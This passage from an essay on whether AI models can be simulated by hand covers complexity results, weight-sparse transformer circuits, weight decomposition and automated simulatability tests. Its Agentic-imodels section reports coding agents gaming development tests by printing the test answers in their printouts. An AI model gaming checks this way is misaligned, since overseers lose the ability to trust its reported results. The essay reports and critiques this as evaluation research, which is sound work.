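Depth seems to add to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof covers networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it assumes that each level in a certain series of complexity classes is harder than the one before.

These results all describe the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse. For example, changing any box on the 20-box form reverses the answer of the network that checks for an odd number of ticks, so the smallest change that reverses its answer is always one box. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for features that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Trained networks may well be easier to analyse than ones designed to encode puzzles.

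"Quick" can also mislead when the model is huge. The decision tree for the same 20-box task has more than a million questions, and one pass through it visits them all.

Suppose a language model's prompt has 1,000 tokens and its vocabulary has 100,000. There are about 100 million ways to change one token and 5 quadrillion ways to change two. Running the model on every two-token change is infeasible, and the theory doesn't guarantee a shortcut, though it doesn't rule out a good method for the models people actually use. Barceló and colleagues studied simpler networks with yes-or-no inputs, so their theorems don't apply directly to a language model.

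### Running a model without understanding it

If a billion people shared V4-Pro's 98 billion operations, each would do 98, just within the limit of roughly 100 that the worksheet study suggests. They would have to wait for one another, since each layer uses the results of the one before. Together they could produce the next token, but none of them would know why the calculation led to that token.

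The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had a similar idea in *The Game* (1961), in which a stadium full of people acts as a computer. According to Daily Nous' *Did a Story about a Computer Made of Humans Scoop Searle’s*, 1,400 people follow instructions to act as memory cells and other components. Together they translate a sentence from Portuguese, although none of them understands the language.

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980, known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Some critics replied that the understanding could belong to the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head and still understand no Chinese.

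Searle asked whether running a program is enough to understand a language, while simulatability raises the question of whether running a model is enough to understand the model. Whoever wrote the program for Dneprov's stadium could presumably explain how it translated the sentence, even without speaking good Portuguese. But a training algorithm sets a language model's weights, so there may be nobody who can give that kind of explanation.

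Lipton's test requires only that a person carry out the calculation, which makes it vulnerable to this objection. But Lipton introduced the test with a stricter idea, that a person could "contemplate the entire model at once". This suggests a defence of simulatability, that someone working through a model small enough to run by hand can usually see all of its steps together and notice how they interact.

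That is how a reader of the Broward list can spot its odd birthday effects without running it again. But each person in the crowd of a billion has seen only a billionth of the calculation, so none of them can discover anything like this.

But the defence relies on the total size of the model. A clerk who follows only one path at a time through a deep decision tree may understand the tree no better than the people in the stadium understood their program.

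Users may not look at a model as a whole even when it is small. In the apartment experiments, people could see the whole two-input formula and still accepted its worst predictions too readily. To understand a model, people need a reason to examine it and some skill, as well as the ability to see all of it.

### What to do about models nobody can run

Some researchers want to keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. Cynthia Rudin's evidence on predicting rearrest supports this for structured data, where simple models lose little accuracy. The recommendation is much harder to follow for tasks that start with ordinary language, because nobody has a points score that can translate a letter or summarise a patient's notes. A hospital could use a language model to turn the notes into yes-or-no answers and then add up the points by hand. The doctor could check the addition, but nobody could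 run the language model's step by hand, and that step is the most likely to go wrong.

Others would accept opacity when a model is capable enough. Lipton partly supports this view. He notes that human brains are black boxes, and that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Insisting on transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but delay better health care in the long term. He also warns against giving up accuracy just to satisfy institutions that are biased against new methods.

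The comparison with people is fair but limited, because society has other ways of checking human experts, such as track records, review by colleagues and malpractice suits. Experts' mistakes are also somewhat familiar. Lipton similarly argues that trust in a model depends on which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. Handing over control may do little harm if the model fails mostly where people also fail, but human supervision is still useful if the model fails on cases that people find easy.

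Whether people can safely rely on a frontier model therefore depends largely on how well tests reveal its mistakes beforehand. Tests on past records would not have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma. Researchers found that error by reading the model, which they could not have done with 49 billion weights. Asking an opaque model to explain itself would not solve this problem, because its explanation can be plausible but false.

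A third group of researchers hopes to understand large models at a higher level than single operations. An engineer can explain how a steam engine works using temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. A language model might also have parts with recognisable jobs. Li cites research that found some layers of these models work like a memory, with particular neurons responsible for individual facts. Researchers have located such facts and edited them without working through all 98 billion operations by hand.

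Like a proxy tree, a description at this level can match the model on the cases someone checked and fail on others. Researchers can test it by changing the part in question and seeing whether the output changes as predicted, but this is weaker than working through every step. Ordinary training also does not favor keeping a model's parts separate, so one job may involve a great many weights. Some researchers have therefore started training transformers, the type of network behind language models, with almost all weights set to zero, hoping that each job will use few enough connections for a person to follow.

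## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

In one such attempt, published by OpenAI in November 2025 as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models of this kind on Python code. A person still couldn't run a whole model by hand, but could follow the few connections behind a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark.

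### What a transformer computes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text. Each place in the list is called a channel, and most of these models had 2,048 channels. The token itself sets the starting numbers. After that, each layer reads some channels, calculates something and adds the results back. Two kinds of layer alternate:

- An MLP layer is a small network like the late-train one, with units called neurons in the middle. It works on one token at a time.
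- An attention layer moves information between tokens. The current token computes a query, and it and every earlier token compute a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. If two tokens have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of −2 and 1, the current token receives 0.9×(−2) + 0.1×1 = −1.7.

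At the end, the model converts the last token's channels into a score for every possible next token.

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron is connected to every channel, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a dense network squeezes the work of a much larger, tidier network into too few neurons.

### Keeping only the largest weights

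Gao and colleagues used a standard training algorithm, but after every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −1.2 and the limit was two, only 0.9 and −1.2 would be kept. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to displace another one.

Training began with all the weights in use, and the researchers usually reduced the number allowed to be non-zero over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ended up non-zero. The researchers also let only about a quarter of the neurons and other internal values be non-zero at a time.

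This differs from mixture-of-experts models like V4-Pro, which use few of their weights for any one token but have almost no weights equal to zero. The OpenAI models kept one dense part, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but a person would only have to look up one row.

Allowing fewer non-zero weights made the models worse at predicting code. Adding channels without allowing more non-zero weights made them better at it and shrank the parts that do particular jobs. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron can have fewer.

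### Isolating the circuit for one task

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it chooses between "in" and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while". In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task without the rest. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of a token's channels. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. So a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

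The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches, with a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training text, which the researchers call mean ablation. For example, if a neuron averages 0.3 over the Python training data, it outputs 0.3 for every input once it is switched off. Later layers still get a typical value from it, but that value carries no information about the current input.

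The target was an average loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. For any given target loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model in place, performance on the task collapsed.

Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because in a dense model an edge connects every pair of nodes in neighbouring positions. It is still the right count for someone who wants to run the circuit by hand, since each edge is a multiplication.

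### Closing a quotation mark by hand

Python accepts strings in single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit that picks the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it uses five of the token's channels, two neurons and a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer).

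Suppose the code so far is `print('hello`, split into the tokens `print`, `('` and `hello`. The model has to choose between `')` and `")`. A reader can follow what happens from the signs of the numbers alone.

1. The token `('` switches on one channel. A double quote would have switched on a different one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. The first is positive for either kind of quote, so it works as a quote detector. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At `('`, the detector is positive and the second neuron is negative.
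3. Much later, the attention head compares `hello` with each token so far. Its query is always the same positive number, and its key is the quote detector, so the product is largest at `('` and nearly all the attention goes there.
4. The head's value is the second neuron's output, which is negative at `('`. The head copies this negative number to `hello`.
5. A negative number raises the score of `')` over `")`, so the circuit closes the string with a single quote.

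If the string had opened with a double quote, the sign in steps 2 and 4 would be positive and the answer would be `")`.

Nine edges at three tokens require at most 27 multiplications, plus three for the query and keys, which is well under the roughly 100 operations at which people seemed to fail in the worksheet study. Computing the exact numbers would take much longer, because the attention shares involve exponentials and the model rescales each token's channels based on their overall size. The circuit picks only the type of quote and doesn't determine whether the string should end there.

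### Predicting a failure on long lists

A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with `]` or, if one list is inside another, with `]]`. In simplified form, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens, which gives the number of opening brackets per token. A second head checks whether that number is high enough to indicate a nested list.

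In an invented example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.15. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the circuit correctly outputs `]`. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so it correctly outputs `]]`.

But an average is an unreliable way to count brackets. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens and still has 2 opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly writes `]`. Conversely, if a two-token comment containing a stray opening bracket is put in front of the flat list, the average rises to 2/12, or 0.17, which is enough to make the circuit wrongly write `]]`.

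Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model. As nested lists got longer, the average fell and the model failed to write `]]` correspondingly more often. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they too rely on something like an average.

I find this the most convincing result in the paper. It resembles noticing the odd birthday effects in the Broward list, except that here the researchers learned something about models they could not read. But as with the flaw in the apartment-price formula, the people who found it were experts looking for a flaw.

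### What the method costs

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand. Each took one researcher about a day, which included removing nodes that the automatic search had failed to remove. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some duplicated parts and scaled up what remained to compensate. They described the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, only in outline.

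Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, while the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

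The researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. The researchers conclude that fully interpreting a frontier model with their method, or training an interpretable one from scratch, will be infeasible. More capable models might even do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the need to train a special model a downside that they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

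### Bridges to a dense model

To avoid that downside, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's channels into the sparse model's and back.

Training rewarded accurate translation between the two models. It also rewarded hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model. Unlike a proxy tree, which only has to match a network's final answers, the sparse model also has to match the dense model's intermediate results at every layer.

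In one test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quote. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have had for a single quote, then used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in `return True` like one ending in `while True`, which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

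Both tests used four-layer models. The researchers call the results preliminary and suggest that a bridged sparse model could cover one narrow but important kind of behaviour in a larger model, such as deception, instead of everything the larger model does.

### Does the circuit match the model?

The search for a circuit directly rewards only accuracy on the task and small size, so it could assemble a mechanism that the complete model never uses.

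Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found several cases of this. He trained his own sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of his three tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third the advantage was weaker. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

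Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet in many of the 77 successful searches, the circuit got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong. Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, one responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in the circuit.

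Drori froze removed nodes at zero instead of at their average values, which made his circuits smaller and, he suspects, less faithful. When he used averages, the "he" or "she" circuit needed about 100 nodes. He attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to the sparse training. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit because predictions made from it held in the complete model.

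Removing weights after training may not help at all. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image classifiers pruned this way. Their circuits contained fewer weights only because the models had fewer overall, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the model's weights as before pruning.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit covers one task, but the same weight may be used in many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model sees.

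They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for those places, each a short Python function such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

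Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and restoring it only at the tokens "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.341. The rule "import or from" then recovers 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 90% of the increase. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would recover the whole increase without explaining what the weight does.

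The table gives the share of non-zero MLP weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose rules held reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
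| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns.)

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same design. Sparse training raised the share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule roughly sixfold, but around 90% still had none. Some of those weights may have a clear function that a rule about nearby tokens can't express. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 and passed when rules could refer to tokens up to eight positions back.

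Even a perfect rule of this kind explains only when a weight matters. It doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the calculation.

### Taking apart the weights of existing models

Several groups now try to get similar parts out of dense models without training a sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

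W ≈ A × B

- W is the original matrix, which connects every input to every output.
- A connects each input to a few new intermediate units.
- B connects each of those units to a few outputs.

A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections. Using 1,000 intermediate units that each read 20 inputs and write to 20 outputs would reduce this to 40,000 connections. The method chooses the connections so that A × B gives nearly the same results as W on typical inputs.

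The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and removed about 68% of the connections. After they retrained the remaining values, the model's loss was 3.44. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. Its loss was 3.45, and training it took 2.9 billion tokens of text, while decomposing GPT-2 Small took 21 million. However, they trained the from-scratch model without OpenAI's limit on non-zero internal values, and both models were far denser than one with 1 non-zero weight in 1,000. They replaced only one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

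*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the matrices of a dense model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple parts. About 10,000 parts had a noticeable effect, and an average token needed only 205 of them. Running the model with only the parts each token needed made it less accurate, about as good as the original had been roughly a tenth of the way through its training.

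The VPD method directly addresses unfaithful circuits. If two parts push a score by +5 and −5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, and a careless search will treat both as unnecessary. VPD therefore lets an adversary put back any combination of the removed parts, and counts a part as unnecessary only if the prediction stays the same whichever combination the adversary chooses.

The stricter search kept many more parts of the model than the ordinary one. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The ordinary search found six parts that raised this to 90%, and their role could be neatly explained in terms of a female noun and a verb that needs an object. But when the adversary restored some of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.05%. The stricter search kept 150 parts. For closing an angle bracket, the ordinary search kept 14 parts and the stricter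 one kept 158, and the researchers could not work out what all of them did. I suspect many published circuits would also grow under the stricter search.

It is unclear whether VPD works on bigger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it and their own method to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four pieces of text that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for their method's parts and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. Their method trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD trains them to reproduce the model's final predictions. They compared the methods on only one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They also used their own method to link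 parts from several layers into a circuit for a well-studied language task.

### A runnable part

The quote-closing circuit is simulatable by Lipton's test if the circuit counts as the model. A person can work through it to its answer in a few minutes and see every step at once. If the model is the complete transformer, the circuit is closer to a proxy tree, because running it by hand gives the transformer's answer only where the circuit and the transformer agree.

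Nobody could run the complete transformer by hand. With 10 million non-zero weights, one token would take about 20 million operations. At five seconds per operation, that is more than three years of non-stop work. Skipping the three quarters of internal values that are zero would still leave about nine months. A person couldn't run a dense model by hand using VPD's parts either. Each part contains at least 1,536 numbers, so the 205 parts for one token need more than 300,000 multiplications, and the person would first have to know which 205 to use.

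Decomposability doesn't require a person to finish the calculation, but it applies to every parameter. The four main components of the quote-closing circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 connect those components to the rest of the network, where they may do other jobs. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges in total. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted. I would therefore call only a few parts of them simulatable. Sparse training has made the whole model more decomposable than a dense one, but most of its weights still have no known meaning.

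## Models written for a language model to simulate

Agentic-imodels, a system published in May 2026, produces small prediction models for a language model to read. AI agents now do much routine data analysis by fitting a model to a table, printing the result as text and drawing conclusions from the printout. Most statistical software prints its results for people, but Agentic-imodels is meant to produce printouts that an agent can use more reliably.

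### A coding agent in a loop

The system works on regression models for data in tables. In outline, each round goes like this:

1. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, writes or rewrites the program for a model. The program includes a function that prints the fitted model as text.
2. The system fits the model to 65 datasets and ranks its prediction errors against those of other models.
3. It also fits the model to artificial data, gives the printed text to a second language model, and asks questions about how the fitted model behaves.
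4. The coding agent uses both scores to plan its next attempt.

In most runs the second language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Over ten runs, the agents tried 716 models, and the language models answered about 38,000 questions. (Some of the 65 datasets look like copies. One on computer activity appears three times under different numbers.)

The researchers call a printout simulatable if a language model can answer the questions from it. Unlike in Lipton's test, the reader is a machine and has only the text that the program prints.

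### The 200 questions

The coding agents worked with 43 tests during development, and the researchers kept another 157 for afterwards. One of the published printouts shows what the tests involve. It is headed "Ridge Regression", which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it gives this formula:

prediction = 1.9688×x₀ + 0.5194×x₁ + 1.5351×x₂ − 0.1190

It also lists a fourth input, x₃, as having no effect. These invented questions follow five of the six kinds of test:

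- What is the prediction when x₀ is 1 and x₁ and x₂ are both 2? The sum is 1.97 + 1.04 + 3.07 − 0.12 = 5.96.
- How much does the prediction change if x₀ rises by 1? It goes up by 1.97.
- What value of x₀ would bring the prediction to 8? The prediction has to rise by 2.04, so x₀ has to rise by 1.04, to 2.04.
- Which input has no effect? The answer is x₃.
- Can someone compute the prediction in ten operations or fewer? Yes, because it takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions.

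The sixth kind uses data with curves, steps or interactions between inputs.

Across all the models in the main runs, the reader named the most important input 97% of the time and got a simple prediction right 90% of the time. It did much worse on long sums. It passed 24% of the time when twelve inputs all mattered, and 13% of the time on a question comparing two complicated cases. People in the worksheet study also struggled with the longest calculations.

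But the held-out tests don't follow that pattern. The pass rate was 29% for predictions from linear data with two to four inputs and 90% for those with seven to nine, even though no person would find the longer sums easier. Each group contains only three questions, so details such as how close an answer had to be to pass may explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason to be careful about treating a pass rate as a measure of how hard a model is to run.

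### Results against 16 standard models

TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate of the 16 baselines, but its printout was enough to pass only 17% of the tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%. An evolved model called HingeEBM passed 71% and ranked close to TabPFN in accuracy.

HingeEBM's lead of two percentage points over ordinary linear regression is about three of the 157 tests, so it is barely more readable. Its advantage is that it predicts much better.

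The results depend partly on which language model reads the printouts. The researchers also gave 41 of the models to GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, and the scores correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-4o. But TabPFN's score fell to about zero, and a version of HingeEBM passed 50%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was right by chance. Much of TabPFN's 17% with GPT-4o therefore probably came from lucky guesses.

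When GPT-5.4 was the reader inside the loop, the coding agent favoured different models, including many plain linear ones. The best passed 71–73% of the held-out tests, again only slightly more than ordinary linear regression.

### Better data analysis, according to a language model

The researchers also tested whether the new models help agents with real data analysis. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 datasets with research questions, such as whether gender affected mortgage decisions. Four agents worked on each dataset with standard tools and then with the Agentic-imodels package.

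| Agent | Standard tools | With Agentic-imodels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

(The researchers report that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but their detailed scores show the second agent slipping from 7.9 to 7.7 on the one about California schools.)

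Extra attention to modelling doesn't seem to explain the gains. When the prompt instead recommended either of two older packages of interpretable models, the weaker agents hardly improved and Codex gained less than 3%.

A language model graded the reports for correctness, completeness and clarity. It had analyses by human experts to compare them with, which makes grading easier, but it might still give higher scores to reports that quote tidy coefficients. This could be checked by giving some agents a package that prints equally tidy but wrong coefficients. If their scores rose too, the grader would be rewarding the format.

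### Printing the answers

Some of the evolved models scored well on the 43 development tests and much worse on the 157 new ones. The researchers read their code and found that many had cheated by including answers to the development tests in their printouts. To give an invented example, a model might print its formula and then add "for x₀ = 2 and all other inputs 0, the answer is 6.1", because that exact question is in the tests. The problem was worst when Codex ran at its highest reasoning setting.

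The researchers caught this with the held-out tests and suggest hiding the development questions from the coding agent in future. They also report that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.65 once they exclude the suspicious models. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they excluded models for having a large gap between the two scores. Even at 0.65, one score accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the other.

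### When the printout is not the model

A more serious problem is that the formula above, despite its ridge regression heading, is the printout of HingeEBM, which makes its predictions in another way.

HingeEBM first fits an equation built from hinges. A hinge is zero on one side of a cut-off and a straight line on the other, like ReLU, so the equation can bend. If enough of a pattern remains in the errors, the program then fits an explainable boosting machine, a larger additive model, to correct them. The printout omits this second stage and replaces the first stage's bends with a single slope for each input.

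The researchers fitted the model to 300 artificial examples, so the right answers are known. The data follow the rule 2×x₀ + 0.5×x₁ plus an effect of x₂, with some noise. That effect is 1.5×x₂ when x₂ is positive and only 0.3×x₂ when it is negative. The printed slope of 1.5351 is about right for positive values but five times too steep for negative ones. (The researchers describe it as an average effect, but the average of the two slopes is 0.9.)

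For an input with x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the rule gives 2 + 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, and the full HingeEBM should predict a value close to that if its hidden stages have learned the bend. A reader who follows the printout perfectly gets 1.97 + 1.04 − 3.07 − 0.12 = −0.18.

SmartAdditive, another evolved model, has a more helpful printout. It gives a weight only for inputs whose effect is nearly a straight line, and a table of values for the rest. For the same example, the printout gives 1.90 + 0.79 + 0.54 − 0.92 = 2.31. But its heading, "Ridge Regression", is wrong for this model too.

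Hidden parts are common among the ten models the researchers highlight. The table shows six of them. Ranks run from 0 for the most accurate model to 1 for the least accurate.

| Model | What makes the prediction | What the printout shows | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | hinges plus a boosting machine | one linear equation | 0.19 | 71% |
| HybridGAM | additive curves plus a random forest | the curves | 0.29 | 68% |
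| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | gradient boosting (many small trees) | a short formula | 0.36 | 80% |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | linear model with at most 8 inputs | the linear model | 0.58 | 73% |
| TinyDTDepth2 | decision tree with four end points | the tree | 0.59 | 71% |
| SmartAdditive | additive curves | weights and tables | 0.62 | 73% |

The three models with hidden parts are the most accurate. TinyDTDepth2, which anyone can run by answering two questions, passes as many tests as HingeEBM. The test score therefore can't distinguish a simple model from a complicated model with a simple description.

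The printed calculation differs from the hidden one as a proxy tree differs from its network, but here the program also presents the proxy as the model. No single model has both the accuracy in the table, which comes from the hidden calculation, and the readability of the printed one.

A misleading printout should lower the test score, since the questions are about the model's behaviour, but this may happen only rarely. Many of the tests use simple artificial data, where the first stage leaves little for the boosting machine to correct. The real datasets used to measure accuracy are messier, so the hidden stage probably corrects more there.

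Simplified printouts have a reasonable defence: the task on BLADE is to learn about mortgages or schools, not about HingeEBM, and a good linear summary of the data is useful whichever model makes the predictions. With HingeEBM's printed weights, agents detected a small effect of gender in the mortgage data. But if the printout serves as a summary of the data, the printed equation is the model that matters, and its own accuracy should count. The program could easily calculate that accuracy and how often the equation agrees with the full model, then print both figures under the formula.

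### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Language models are attractive substitutes for human participants because they cost so little. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, while the thousand participants in the worksheet study received $3,500 in total. In their experiments, a language model called the simulator reads some texts with the labels that a classifier gave them, and sometimes explanations of the classifier. It then tries to predict the classifier's labels for new texts. Poché and colleagues present this as an approximation that can motivate human studies, not replace them.

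*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026 by a group that included some of the same researchers, repeated and extended the experiments. It used six sets of texts, including film reviews and short biographies, and four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters. The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time.

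Given only the possible label names, simulators matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It had seen no examples of these mistakes, so the same texts were probably hard for both. Explanations typically raised the scores of three simulators by only one to three percentage points, and they lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. A simulator gave the same answer under any two types of prompt 77–90% of the time.

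Simulators were judging the text instead of predicting the classifier, most clearly on the film reviews. They agreed with the classifier on 45–53% of the reviews, but in two types of prompt without examples they gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally made their scores worse.

The quality of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference to the score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both averaged 0.712.

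ConSim had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the labels with names like "Class_1", but that created another shortcut. The researchers added a deliberately useless explanation that only named the hidden class, for example by pairing "Class_0" with the word "surgeon". This explanation revealed nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method and scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

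They recommend including this kind of cheating explanation as a baseline that a method must beat to count as useful. They also suggest testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, using several strong simulators, reporting effect sizes, and choosing tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. Their results cover text classifiers and fairly small simulators that did not reason before answering, so larger models may do better.

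Agentic-imodels mostly avoids the first shortcut because its artificial inputs have names like x₀, so a reader has no prior knowledge to use. The second shortcut resembles the printouts that included test answers, because in both cases the text contains the answer without explaining the model. Adding two controls to the 157 tests, one with a blank printout and one with a printout from the wrong model, would show how much a reader could score by guessing.

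### What reaches the person

The language model is used to answer broad questions about HingeEBM, such as which inputs matter and what would change the result. It isn't needed for the predictions themselves, because a computer can run the program exactly. A person who can't run HingeEBM by hand relies on the language model for those broader answers. The answers may be wrong because the printout misrepresents HingeEBM or because the language model misreads the printout, and the person may be unable to tell which.

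The person isn't always so dependent. Many of the evolved printouts are short enough to run by hand, and an agent could attach the formula and one worked case to its report. For a longer printout, the agent could test its claims by changing an input, running the program again and showing the person both results. These checks cover only the cases someone tries, but they compare the claim with the actual predictor.

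A high score from a language model may also mean that people would understand the printout. Agentic-imodels describes this as unclear and leaves the question to future studies with people. Related experiments give mixed evidence.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models in place of the participants in a published study. The original participants had seen an app's predictions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe, with one of two types of explanation. The best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions, including all those about predicting the app's output. They did worst on questions about confidence, and their average ratings and accuracy differed from people's. This suggests that language models can sometimes show which type of explanation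 works better, but not how well it works. However, the models were tested on only one study, and its results may have been in their training data.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people and language models more directly. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the volunteers predicted whether it would say the same if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of pins.

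The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with GPT-4's explanations, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They all answered without explanations first, so practice could account for the small gain in accuracy. The language models appeared to benefit far more, with average gains of about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one.

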